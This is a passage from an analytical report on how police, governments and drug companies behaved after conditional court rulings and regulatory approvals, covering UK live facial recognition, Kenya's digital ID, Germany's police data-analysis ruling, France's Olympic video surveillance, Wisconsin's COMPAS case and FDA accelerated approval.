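The figures below come from the judgments, the police, the Home Office and Parliament's science office. They cover different forces and overlapping periods, so they cannot be added together. A dash means these sources give no total.

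| Period | Who was using the technology | Deployments | Faces scanned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2017 to April 2019 | South Wales; the Met and at least two other forces had also tried it | about 50 (South Wales) | about 500,000 (South Wales) |
| 2020 | The Met, in full operation from January | – | – |
| 2021 and 2022 | The Met and South Wales, both by summer 2022 | at least 5 | – |
| 2023 | The Met, with watchlists of about 10,000 or more | – | – |
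| September 2024 to May 2025 | The Met, under its new policy | 130 | 1,707,194 |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | The Met | – | about 3 million |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | The Met's fixed cameras in Croydon | one six-month pilot | over 470,000 |
| March 2026 | 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales | – | – |

South Wales Police averaged about two deployments a month during its trial, while the Met averaged about 16 a month in the first eight months of its new policy. A Met deployment scanned about 13,000 faces on average, compared with about 10,000 in South Wales, so most of the difference in total faces scanned comes from how often the police used the cameras. Because the comparison is between two forces, and London is much larger than South Wales, it shows how far the technology had spread rather than how one force changed.

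Watchlists grew even more. The Met's averaged 15,537 people after September 2024, at least 19 times the length of those the Court of Appeal considered and about 50% longer than the 10,000-photograph list used for the laboratory's headline error rate. The new policy was meant to define more clearly who could be on a list, but it did not make the lists shorter. They had ranged from about 10,000 to 17,000 names in 2023 and 2024, and they ranged from about 13,000 to 19,000 under the new rules.

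In Croydon the police fixed cameras to street furniture instead of sending a van. According to the Home Office, the pilot led to 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 faces scanned. That is close to the rate for the Met's deployments in the year to September 2025, which led to 962 arrests, or about one for every 3,100 faces. The Home Office also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, but that figure doesn't show how much of the fall, if any, was due to the cameras.

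The Met plans to expand its use of live facial recognition with fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Home Office has invested £11 million to triple the number of camera vans available to forces in England and Wales. Nottinghamshire Police has proposed to start using the technology, and eight campaign groups have written to ask it not to (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt*). Home Office documents also describe using live facial recognition for immigration enforcement, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026).

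### Whether Bridges legitimized the expansion

Monika Zalnieriute, a law lecturer in Sydney, predicted much of this in 2021. She accepts that Bridges restricted the police in the short term by requiring clearer rules about whom to look for and where. But she thinks the court also accepted in principle that police may scan very large numbers of people in public, and dismissed the wider danger to protest and political life as hypothetical. It did not require the police to disclose how the software works, and it let each force write its own rules. She concludes that the decision "legitimizes such an expansion".

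The best evidence for her view is how the High Court used Bridges in 2026. Holgate and Farbey cited it when they refused to consider fixed cameras, because the Court of Appeal had also declined to discuss future uses. They also repeated its reasoning that a negligible effect on one person does not become weightier when many people experience it. Bridges, which the police had lost, thus supplied two of the reasons why a later challenge did not limit the scale of use. The law firm CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* tells organizations that the Thompson judgment offers "a practical roadmap for building a lawful policy".

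Some evidence from after 2020 also counts against her. South Wales Police said it would hold back until it had dealt with the court's objections. The Met's 2024 policy is far more specific than anything the Court of Appeal saw, and the laboratory's tests examined bias in the way South Wales Police had failed to. Without Bridges, Thompson and Carlo would have had weaker grounds for challenging the Met's earlier policy, and the Met might have had less reason to rewrite it.

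Much of the growth also had causes other than the courts. Zalnieriute herself notes that South Wales Police received £2.6 million for its facial recognition pilot between 2016 and 2018, before any court had ruled. Ministers later paid for the vans and made the technology part of their police reforms. A judgment about another force's policy would not have led a force to use the cameras if it lacked the money or the interest.

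Zalnieriute's argument about legitimacy is stronger than a causal argument would be. Bridges identified the defects police needed to repair and left any force that repaired them free to expand its use of facial recognition. But it gave police no reason to want more cameras, and the steepest recorded growth came at least four years later.

### The four tests applied to each ruling

| Ruling | Did the police cite it as a reason to expand? | Did use go beyond its scope? | Were conditions unmet? | Would growth have come anyway? |
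| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High Court, 2019 | Not shown | Yes, in London | It set none | Probably |
| Court of Appeal, 2020 | Not shown | Yes, in scale | Never settled for the Met | Probably |
| High Court, 2026 | Yes, in general terms | Yes, if fixed cameras spread | It set no new ones | Probably, perhaps more slowly |

The Met moved to full operation in January 2020, shortly after the 2019 ruling, which covered a different force with different policies. The move resembles the use of the ruling that Barton had warned against, but the Met had been running trials since 2016, and the short interval does not show that it relied on the judgment. This evidence therefore does not support the charge that the Met read the ruling as a license.

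The 2020 ruling directly bound only South Wales Police, but every force could read its conditions. South Wales Police said it would meet them before continuing, so it did not treat the ruling as a license. The Met's response is more doubtful, because four years after the Court of Appeal condemned unclear rules in South Wales, it was still using a policy that it then admitted was partly unclear. The settlement left open whether the policy was unclear enough to be unlawful. According to Ball, what Bridges required in practice had gone almost untested until the Thompson case, nearly six years after the ruling. When nobody outside a force checks whether it meets a condition, enforcement depends on someone who has been harmed taking legal action.

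The 2026 ruling comes closest to meeting the definition. Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, responded that the judgment "confirms that we are deploying this technology responsibly and with care", according to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*. He also said it showed that fairness and accuracy had been part of the design from the start. The judges had found neither of these things, having examined a written policy, set aside complaints about how officers applied it, and heard no developed argument about discrimination. Rowley added that the question was no longer whether to use the technology but why the police would choose not to, and he urged Parliament to enable it rather than "over-regulate" it.

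Two months later, the Met's plan for fixed cameras in the West End and Soho became public. The Met could argue that the court had upheld its whole policy, and that a fixed camera in a crime hotspot complies with that policy as well as a van does. That may be right, since the judges did not forbid fixed cameras. But they expressly refused to consider what permanent cameras would mean, so the Met cannot claim that they approved any. A direct link between the ruling and the new sites is also missing, because Rowley praised the technology in general and did not say that the ruling cleared the way for them.

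Not every controversial use after the judgment went beyond it. In mid-May 2026 the Met scanned faces while policing "Unite the Kingdom", a far-right rally in central London. Its policy allows cameras at public events where the Met has intelligence of a threat to public safety, and officers must consider whether scanning will deter people from protesting. The court upheld those rules even though the Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public watchdog, had argued that protests require a stronger justification. If the Met had the necessary intelligence and followed its rules, the deployment was within the judgment.

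Much of the expansion was under way before the court ruled. The Croydon pilot began six months before the ruling and ended the month before it. The Met's figures also suggest that it was already scanning faces at a rising rate. It scanned about 210,000 a month in the first eight months of the new policy and, if the annual total of three million is about right, more than 300,000 a month in the next four. The Notting Hill Carnival, which brings large crowds to London in August, may account for part of that rise.

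The ruling probably still mattered. Before it, the Home Office had said that the patchwork of existing law did not give police the confidence to use facial recognition at "significantly greater scale". If legal doubt was holding forces back, a clear win would remove some of it. Malcolm Dowden, a privacy specialist at the law firm Pinsent Masons, expected the decision to lead to wider use, including in immigration control. The immigration documents appeared six months later, which fits his forecast but does not show the ruling caused them. The vans already had political backing, and a defeat for the Met would have been more likely to change the plans than no lawsuit at all.

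### The appeal and the promised law

Thompson and Carlo said in April that they would appeal the High Court's ruling, which stands unless a higher court reverses it. An appeal on the same grounds would again be about whether the Met's rules are clear enough, so even a win could lead to another rewritten policy rather than fewer cameras, as happened in South Wales.

A limit on scale is more likely to come from Parliament. On November 4, 2026, the government promised a law that would let police use facial recognition only when it is proportionate and officers believe wanted people could be in the area. A legal code of practice would set common rules for all forces, replacing the rules each force now writes for itself. In extreme cases, the promised watchdog could seek an injunction to stop a force using the technology. The government intends to put the framework in a Police Reform Bill, according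 to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras supports the plan but says lawmakers still have to define the safeguards.

Bridges's lawyers had asked the courts to require a reasonable suspicion, or a real probability, that the people sought might be at the location, and the courts had held that the law did not demand it. The new test, "could be present", is weaker than the one the lawyers proposed. The Met's average deployment under its new policy matched about nine people from a watchlist of more than 15,000. With a list that long, officers could honestly believe that somebody on it might walk down almost any busy street in London.

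## What governments did after conditional court rulings elsewhere

British police decided for themselves whether they had met the conditions the Court of Appeal set in 2020. Courts in Kenya, Germany, France and the United States have also let governments use a technology on certain conditions. Under some of these rulings, a government that did nothing would lose its power to use the technology, while under others it could carry on until somebody sued.

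### Kenya's digital identity system

In 2018 Kenya's parliament authorized a national population database, the National Integrated Identity Management System, to hold fingerprints and other biometric data. Everyone who registered would receive a number, the Huduma Namba, and later a card. Officials collected the data nationwide in March 2019, while opponents, including a group representing the Nubian minority, challenged the system in court.

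On January 30, 2020, three High Court judges accepted most of the government's case (Kenya Law, 2020). They found that the biometric data was necessary for identifying people and that the system's benefits were in the public interest. They struck out only the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates.

The judges' main worry was the lack of rules. The government described its encryption and access controls, but did not dispute that the system lacked specific regulations for its operation and security. There were also no rules for handling children's data or enrolling people without identity papers or usable fingerprints. Kenya's Data Protection Act was two months old and still needed a commissioner and detailed regulations. The judges therefore left the government "at liberty to proceed", but "only on condition that an appropriate and comprehensive regulatory framework" came first.

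The government had to meet this condition before proceeding, and conditions of that kind should be the easiest to enforce. But the court's order did not name anyone to decide whether a framework was appropriate and comprehensive, so the government decided. It passed regulations, according to Vellum's *What next for Huduma Cards*, and announced the rollout of the cards on November 18, 2020, less than ten months after the ruling.

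Six days later the Katiba Institute, which litigates over Kenya's constitution, and the legal scholar Yash Pal Ghai went back to court. They relied on section 31 of the Data Protection Act, which requires an organization to assess the risks before it processes data in ways likely to endanger people's rights. The government had made no such assessment. According to the High Court of Kenya's judgment in *Republic v Mucheru* (2021), the government replied that it had finished collecting the data before the Act took effect, so the duty could not apply. The Data Commissioner, who enforces the Act, took the government's side.

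Judge Jairus Ngaah rejected that argument on October 14, 2021. He reasoned that the right to privacy came from the constitution and was older than the Act, and that the judges in 2020 had already held that the Act covered this data. The state had "put the cart before the horse". He quashed the rollout decision and ordered the government to carry out an assessment before it processed the data or issued cards.

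Ngaah ruled that the government had not followed the data protection law it was supposed to put into effect, not that the regulations fell short of what the 2020 order required. If a condition requires only that rules exist, a government can meet it by enacting the rules and then ignore them.

Ngaah declined to issue a separate order prohibiting the rollout, partly because it was unclear, almost eleven months after the announcement, whether the rollout was still going on or had finished. He also noted that another High Court bench he had presided over had nullified the 2018 Act that created the system because the National Assembly had passed it without the Senate. (The judges in January 2020 had held that the Senate did not need to be involved.) The government had appealed the nullification, and Ngaah did not know the status of the appeal.

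His own order did restrain the government. The government asked the Court of Appeal for permission to go on issuing cards without an assessment, and the judges refused. They found that it was already complying and had applied too late, according to The Standard's *Court dismisses plea to roll out Huduma Namba over data safety*.

The 2020 ruling may not have caused the rollout. Officials had gathered the data ten months earlier, so they clearly already intended to use the system. The ruling gave them a lawful way to proceed, but they went ahead before meeting all the legal requirements.

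### The successor scheme, and why two halts did not last

A new government took office in Kenya in 2022 and replaced the Huduma Namba with the Maisha Namba, a number that each person would receive at birth. In October 2023, the interior minister amended the registration rules to add face and iris data to the identity verification requirements, according to Biometric Update's *Kenya gazettes new digital ID legislation, adds face and iris biometrics*. The government decided on November 1 to begin the rollout.

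The Katiba Institute sued again. On December 5, Judge John Chigiti stopped registration and the issuing of cards until February 6, 2024, K24 TV reported. The order was a temporary stay while the case went ahead, but Biometric Update's *Maisha Namba issuance to resume as Kenyan High Court lifts injunction* describes it as a ruling that the scheme broke the law because it lacked an impact assessment, the same omission as in 2020. Chigiti later let card printing resume and sent the complaint to the court's constitutional division.

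Another judge, Lawrence Mugambi, halted the scheme again on July 25, 2024, in a case brought by the rights group Haki na Sheria. He reasoned that the damage would be hard to remedy if the court eventually found the scheme unconstitutional (The Star, *High Court suspends rollout of new digital IDs*, 2024). He lifted the order on August 12, after the government had shown that the suspension was immediately harming very large numbers of people. He concluded that keeping it was "not in public interest" (Walter, *Court overturns orders blocking Maisha Namba rollout*, 2024).

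The government's lawyers had told him that about 1.2 million people were waiting for identity cards they could not get. A senior official added that some Kenyans were losing job opportunities. Biometric Update's *Kenya’s digital ID delivery back on* reports both arguments and notes that the constitutional challenge to the scheme was still pending.

Mugambi meant both orders to prevent harm that a later judgment could not undo. In July he was concerned about people whose data might end up in an unlawful system, and in August about people with no identity card. The second group was so large because applicants for an ordinary identity card now depended on the new scheme. If officials had kept issuing the old card until the case ended, the court could have suspended the new one with much less harm to the public.

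The scheme has grown since. Biometric Update's *Advocates pick privacy, inclusion holds in Kenya’s Maisha Namba digital ID system* describes continuing complaints about privacy and exclusion in early 2025, and a presidential promise of free cards for first-time applicants. By July 2026 Kenya had reached 1.7 million cards, according to Diarra (2026), in *Kenya’s Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards*. That is surprisingly few, given that 1.2 million people were already waiting two years earlier, so the two figures may count different things. The records behind the cards are growing faster, with more than 42 million identity records digitized by the interior ministry in the 2025/2026 fiscal year, according to Biometric Update's *Kenya moves to institutionalize trust as digital government services expands*. Kenya is also helping to test digital identity for cross-border trade.

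### Germany's ruling on police data analysis

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court let police keep using software that links separate police databases and searches them together, but it set a deadline for fixing the law that allowed this. Police in the state of Hesse used such a platform, hessenDATA, thousands of times a year. It runs on software from the American company Palantir. Hamburg had passed a nearly identical law but had not used it. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties group, challenged the Hamburg law in November 2020 with a journalists' union and other organizations, as it recounts in *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution*.

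On February 16, 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court held both the Hesse and Hamburg provisions unconstitutional. They let police analyze data to prevent serious crimes without an "identifiable danger", meaning particular facts that already point to a threat. According to the court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the laws put almost no limit on the data or the methods, so police could combine records on suspects, witnesses and bystanders and build a full profile "with just one click". Software could also wrongly mark innocent people as suspects because their data was in the system.

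The judges did not object to automated analysis as such. They told lawmakers how to write a valid law, using a sliding scale:

- If the software can draw on wide-ranging data and powerful methods, police may use it only to protect especially weighty interests, such as life or liberty, and only when there is an identifiable danger.
- If the law restricts the data and methods enough to make the intrusion less severe, police may use the software against less serious crime, or on weaker signs of danger when the interest at stake is especially weighty.
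- If the software can reveal no more about people than officers could realistically find by hand, only more slowly, it may be enough that police respect the purposes for which the data was collected.

A state can therefore use a broad tool in rare emergencies or a narrow one for ordinary work. The verdict makes the permitted use depend on the tool's scope, which the British judgments on facial recognition did not do.

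Unlike the High Court in London, the German judges also considered future uses. The two states pointed out that software for unlimited analysis did not yet exist, but the court answered that it had to judge what the laws would allow. Both laws were broad enough to cover self-learning systems and predictions of who might become dangerous, so the judges took those uses into account. A state that later bought more powerful software could not claim that the ruling had left the matter open.

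The court declared Hamburg's provision void immediately. It let Hesse's stand because it was important to police work there, but only until the state passed a new law or until September 30, 2023, whichever came first. In the meantime, police could run a search only if specific facts suggested that someone had committed a particularly serious crime, and if they expected similar crimes that would endanger lives or the security of the state. An officer had to explain in writing why each search qualified. Police could not use information from phone taps, undercover agents, home surveillance or similarly intrusive methods.

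Those interim limits were fairly easy to adopt, since the court based them on how Hesse's police said they already worked. At the hearing, the police had said they used the law more narrowly than it allowed, always starting from a past crime or the suspicion of one. The court held that this practice did not make the law constitutional, but it made a stricter version of the practice compulsory.

### What German states did next

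Hesse's parliament passed a revised law in the summer of 2023, before the deadline, and its police kept hessenDATA. The threat of losing the power led to a new law in less than six months, without anyone having to go back to court, but it did not reduce the number of places where police used such software.

Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, emphasized what the ruling permitted, while DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023) put the prohibition in its headline. On the day of the judgment, Herrmann announced that Bavaria would create a legal basis for its own analysis system, VeRA, and take full account of the court's requirements, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023), but he gave no starting date.

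Bavaria signed a contract with Palantir in 2022, before the ruling. Its parliament authorized the company's system in July 2024, and the police then began using it. Whether Bavaria treated the judgment as a license depends on whether its law meets the court's standard. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte thinks it does not, and filed a constitutional complaint in July 2025.

Baden-Württemberg took a greater risk by committing to pay for Palantir's software eight months before its police had legal power to use it. The police signed the contract in March 2025, and the state parliament authorized the software's use that November. Even if the police never used the software unlawfully in the meantime, the contract could influence the vote, because rejecting authorization would have wasted the money.

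The federal interior ministry decided in 2023 not to adopt VeRA for the federal police forces, but a new minister reopened the question in 2025. The federal and state data protection authorities had meanwhile treated the ruling as a standard for the whole country. The Datenschutzkonferenz's 2023 resolution, *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!*, calls for respecting the constitutional requirements and addresses the intelligence services as well as the police.

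### France's Olympic experiment

France put an end date in the law. In May 2023, parliament allowed the authorities to test software that watches camera footage of large events and alerts an operator to things such as an abandoned bag, a dangerous crowd or a person who has fallen. The law banned facial recognition and ended the experiment on March 31, 2025, more than six months after the Paris Olympics and Paralympics. The Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, upheld the plan in May 2023. It added that officials must withdraw an authorization immediately if the circumstances that justified it no longer exist.

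The law also required an evaluation. In September 2024, before it was ready, the Paris police chief, Laurent Nuñez, told lawmakers that he favored extending the experiment. The evaluation committee, led by the senior judge Christian Vigouroux, reported in January 2025 that the software's performance varied widely. It detected people in closed areas and vehicles going the wrong way fairly well, but it detected abandoned objects poorly. Results for crowds depended heavily on the place and the camera.

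A report like this could have supported a narrower experiment, limited to the tasks the software did well. Instead, the government backed an extension of the whole scheme, which lawmakers added to a bill on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension on April 24, 2025, because it had too little connection with the original bill, and did not rule on whether the surveillance was justified. By then, the legal basis for the experiment had expired.

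Later in 2025 the government included an extension of the experiment to the end of 2027 in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. Because the experiment had an end date, officials who wanted to keep using the software had to ask parliament publicly for more time, and their opponents could cite a critical evaluation. Without an end date, the experiment could have continued after that evaluation without a vote.

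### Written warnings in Wisconsin

The Wisconsin Supreme Court imposed a much lighter condition in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and cited his high score on COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because its formula was a trade secret.

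The court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to keep using the scores, but not to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every presentence report that contains a score must carry written warnings that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. The warnings must also mention research into whether the tool overstates the risk posed by minority offenders.

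The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. That year an unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, also titled *State v. Loomis*, argued that the warnings would probably not make judges much more skeptical. The warnings mention criticisms without indicating how serious those criticisms are, and a judge who cannot see the formula cannot tell how much to discount a score. A busy judge may also welcome a number that seems objective.

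A clerk can confirm that a report contains all five paragraphs of warnings, but not whether they led the judge to give the score less weight. Finding out would require comparing sentences for similar defendants with different scores, before and after the ruling. If the warnings worked, the gap between high and low scorers' sentences should have narrowed. The court did not ask anyone to make that comparison, and its permission to use the scores did not depend on the result.

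### What federal agencies do when courts send decisions back

The cases from Kenya, Germany, France and Wisconsin attracted attention, so they can't show how often governments change course after a court finds fault. In the best-known attempt to measure this, *To the Chevron Station* (1990), Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott tracked what happened after US federal appeals courts "remanded" decisions by federal agencies, or sent them back for the agency to reconsider. Challengers won major changes in the agency's position in about 40% of the remanded cases.

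Even at that rate, the agency's position survived largely intact in most cases. Many of the decisions concerned a single company or person, but William Jordan's *Ossification Revisited* (2000) looked specifically at regulations, using cases from the federal appeals court in Washington between 1985 and 1995. It found that agencies eventually achieved their policy goals in about four out of five cases after the court rejected their reasoning. When a court objects to an agency's reasons, the agency usually supplies better ones, much as the British rulings led to better policies.

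Some American courts go further and leave a defective rule in force while the agency repairs it. They weigh how serious the defect is against the disruption that removing the rule would cause. The repair can take years. In July 2008, the appeals court in Washington struck down the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which limited pollution drifting from power plants into other states, but it restored the rule in December so that the public would not lose its protection. The replacement took effect only in January 2015, after further litigation, so a rule the court had found unlawful stayed in force for another six years.

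In that case the delay kept pollution down, and the rule covered roughly the same power plants throughout. But the use of a technology that is still spreading would grow during such a delay. If it doubled every year, it would be 64 times as high after a six-year repair as when the court ruled. Schuck and Elliott measured whether an agency changed its position, and Jordan measured whether it got its policy through. Neither measured whether the disputed activity grew while the agency reconsidered. Their results are good evidence that agencies often keep their policies after losing in court, but they cannot show how much a deployer would expand in the meantime.

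### Repair first or repair later

| Ruling | Could use continue immediately? | If the government did nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kenya, 2020 | No, new rules had to come first | The system had to wait, but nobody was assigned to check |
| Kenya, 2021 | No, an impact assessment had to come first | The cards stayed on hold |
| Germany, 2023: Hamburg | No | The police had no power under the voided provision |
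| Germany, 2023: Hesse | Yes, under strict interim limits | The power lapsed after seven and a half months |
| France, 2023 | Yes, under the experiment's limits | The power lapsed in March 2025 |
| Wisconsin, 2016 | Yes, with warnings | Judges could keep using the scores |

Requiring governments to fix problems before deployment did not reliably prevent early deployment. Kenya's 2020 order had stricter terms than the German court's ruling on Hesse, yet Kenya announced its rollout without the required assessment, while Hesse passed its new law on time. Hesse's lawmakers knew exactly when the police would lose their power. Kenya's ministers could declare themselves ready, which left the Katiba Institute to prove otherwise.

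Germany's politics may have contributed to its success along with the deadline. Its governments are used to rewriting laws that the Constitutional Court rejects, and Hesse's police badly wanted to keep their software. A deadline gives a government the strongest reason to act when the government values the power it is about to lose. A deadline would do less to ensure that a safeguard, such as the written explanation for every search, keeps working after the new law passes.

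It was also easy for the court to be strict with Hamburg, because police there had never used the provision and striking it down disrupted no police work. The court spared the law that police already relied on, as one would expect if existing use makes a system harder to stop.

Kenya is a clearer comparison, because its courts halted digital identity cards both before and after people came to depend on them. In 2021 Kenyans could still get the old identity card, and the government tried but failed to get the order against the Huduma card suspended. In 2024, with 1.2 million applicants waiting, the halt lasted less than three weeks. The legal arguments and the schemes were different, so dependence may not explain the whole contrast, but it was the reason Mugambi gave for changing his mind. A court that may want to stop a system later should consider requiring the government to keep the old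 one running until the case is over.

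## What companies did after conditional approvals by regulators

There are few court rulings on new technology, but regulators have issued large numbers of conditional approvals for medicines, construction projects and medical devices for decades, and researchers have followed up on many of them. Companies that receive these approvals earn money from each additional sale, so they have a strong reason to expand and little reason to hurry a study that might end the sales.

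### Drugs sold while the proof is pending

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a company to show that a new drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better. In 1992, when AIDS patients were dying while they waited for new treatments, it began offering accelerated approval for serious conditions. This allows a company to rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumor shrinkage that the agency considers reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company may then sell the drug while it runs a confirmatory trial to test whether the benefit exists.

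The confirmatory trial is a condition to be met after approval, by a date the company and the agency agree on. According to *Project Confirm*, FDA's public record of these approvals for cancer drugs, the agency converts the approval to a regular one if the trial verifies the benefit. If it doesn't, the company can withdraw the drug, or the agency can do so after a public hearing. Until then, the drug's label must say that continued approval "may be contingent upon verification and description of clinical benefit". Each approval covers one indication, meaning one use in one group of patients, so a drug can lose its approval for breast cancer and keep the one for bowel cancer.

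In June 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, after its outside advisers had voted against regular approval. The decision prompted the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) to check how often companies finish their confirmatory trials on time. Its 2022 report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, covers 278 approvals from 1992 to 2021. Of these, 104 still had unfinished trials, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were more than five years late, one of them by nearly twelve years. The public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on the 18 drugs with late trials.

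Long delays may have become rarer since then. In *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano found 24 overdue requirements in January 2026, half of them less than five months late and seven more than a year late. They counted late final reports, whereas the inspector general counted late trials, so the totals aren't strictly comparable.

Most companies eventually produce some kind of answer about whether their product works. *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, by Friends of Cancer Research, a group that supports the program, counts 344 approvals up to the end of 2024. The FDA had converted 189 of them to full approval, and 45 had been withdrawn. Of the other 110, all but 23 were less than five years old. In its own defense, the FDA says that only 6% of the products approved at least ten years ago are still on sale without confirmation, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Argues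 Very Few Accelerated Approvals Remain On Market Without Confirmation*. Some of those are antibiotics for inhaled anthrax, which nobody can test properly without an outbreak.

### What counts as confirmation

These totals count every conversion as a success. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined trial results for 46 cancer approvals granted between 2013 and 2017, each of which had more than five years to produce results. The FDA had converted 29 of them (63%) to regular approval, but only 20 (43%) had shown a clinical benefit, meaning longer survival or better quality of life. The agency therefore converted at least nine without proof of either.

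The researchers also examined the evidence behind all 48 conversions of cancer drugs approved between 2013 and 2023. The FDA based 40% of them on survival, according to AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), an account from the conference where the team presented its work. For nearly all the others, the agency accepted another surrogate, most often the time before a patient's cancer grew. It converted one drug despite a negative trial. A company can therefore often meet the condition with surrogate evidence, even though the condition was needed because the original evidence was also a surrogate.

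There is a reasonable case for some of these conversions. When patients in the comparison group get worse, doctors often switch them to the new drug, which makes survival in the two groups look more alike and can hide a real benefit. But if a trial's design makes it unlikely to detect longer survival, the agency should have settled on a better test before the drug went on sale, when it had the most influence over the company.

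Conversion also tends to widen the approval. In 63% of the 48 cases, the regular approval was for a different use, usually a broader one and often for patients at an earlier stage of treatment. FDA explains that patients rarely want to join a trial in which they might not get a drug that their doctor can already prescribe. Companies therefore often run the confirmatory trial in people who have had fewer treatments, for whom the drug is not yet approved. The wider approval is legitimate, since it rests on a trial in the new group, but the patients for whom FDA first approved the drug may never get the confirmation they were promised as a condition of that approval.

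### Who takes the drug in the meantime

Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated that about 179,000 people on Medicare, which insures Americans aged 65 and over, took cancer drugs before the FDA had settled the drugs' status. The estimate covers 90 uses approved between 2012 and 2020. About 45% of the patients took a drug for a use in which it proved to lengthen life. Another 17% took one for a use that was later withdrawn, and by 2020 that share had risen to 26%.

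Early access gave these patients about 76,000 additional years of life, an average of five months each. Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for more than two thirds of the gain, while nearly half of the 90 uses produced none. The FDA says that accelerated approval has brought cancer drugs to patients a median of 3.1 years sooner, and many people with advanced cancer cannot expect to live that long. Requiring full proof first would have spared tens of thousands of people a useless drug, but patients would have lost most of those additional years.

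The breast cancer results suggest that the trade could be better. Three of the six breast cancer uses turned out to lengthen life, and the agency or the company settled their status after an average of 16 months. Settling the other three took an average of 36 months, so drugs without a proven survival benefit had more than twice as long to gain patients under a provisional approval. Six uses are too few to establish a rule, but companies do have a strong incentive to report good results sooner than bad ones.

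### What changed when trials had to start first

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to refuse accelerated approval unless a confirmatory trial is already under way, though the trial can still end after sales begin. The same law requires companies to report on their trials every six months and lets the agency withdraw drugs faster.

The FDA first used the power in March 2024, when it refused to approve odronextamab, a commercially valuable drug from the large American company Regeneron, for two kinds of lymphoma. BioCentury's *First complete response letter for lack of confirmatory trial enrollment* reports that the company said the only obstacle was the number of patients enrolled in its confirmatory trials. The company responded by enrolling more patients. Eleven months after the refusal, Regeneron (2025) announced that it had met the FDA's enrollment target for one of the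 two lymphomas and that the FDA was reviewing the drug again.

The law's overall effect is less certain. Of 11 new drugs given accelerated approval in 2023, ten had confirmatory trials under way or finished, according to Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?*. But in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, a study of cancer approvals from before the law, about three quarters of the trials had already begun by the time of approval. At that older rate, at least ten of 11 drugs would have trials under way or finished by chance about one time in five.

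Starting the confirmatory trial early seems to shorten the wait for full approval. Accelerated approvals of cancer drugs took an average of three years to convert if the trial was under way at the time of approval and 4.9 years if it began later, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*. Part of the difference may be that companies with more money and more promising drugs can start sooner.

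Withdrawals have also sped up. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, count six withdrawn cancer uses between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since. Most companies withdrew voluntarily when the agency asked, and only three have ever fought a withdrawal. The maker of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, kept it on the market for 30 months after the agency proposed to remove it, while Pepaxto, a drug for a blood cancer, was removed in seven months under the new law. But the new law cannot explain the whole increase, because the inspector general had already noticed a surge in withdrawals in 2021.

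The FDA can still make exceptions. In September 2025 it approved Forzinity for Barth syndrome, an inherited disease with fewer than 150 known patients in the United States, before the confirmatory trial had begun. The manufacturer was short of money and had planned to pay for the trial by selling a voucher that came with the approval. With so few patients and so little money, a strict requirement to start the trial first might have prevented both the approval and the trial.

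The case of Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, is harder to defend. The disease is fatal and wastes the muscles, and the therapy costs $3.2 million per patient. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2023 for children who could still walk. In the confirmatory trial, treated children improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale, against 1.9 points for those given placebo, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The FDA still converted the accelerated approval to full approval in 2024, partly because families valued improvements on secondary measures such as the time a child took to stand up. It also extended accelerated approval to patients who could no longer walk. Several patients then died of liver failure. In 2025 the FDA demanded that the company stop shipping the therapy, but after parents protested, it let treatment resume for patients who could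 walk.

The regulator widened the approval after the trial had failed, so the manufacturer, Sarepta, did not have to exceed the approval or breach its terms. Such decisions appear to be a minority. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, a 2025 review of 24 drugs, found problems with three, all of which the FDA had approved despite concerns from its own reviewers or advisers. Two of the three have since left the market, and the third drug's trial is late.

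After the FDA approved Aduhelm, Medicare effectively limited its use by announcing that it would cover Aduhelm and similar drugs only under a program that collects further evidence about them. Critics objected that Medicare was demanding data the FDA had not asked for. Few patients could pay the $56,000 a year themselves, and the drug never reached the millions of people with Alzheimer's disease its approval covered. Its manufacturer, Biogen, abandoned it in 2024.

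### Construction projects approved on promises

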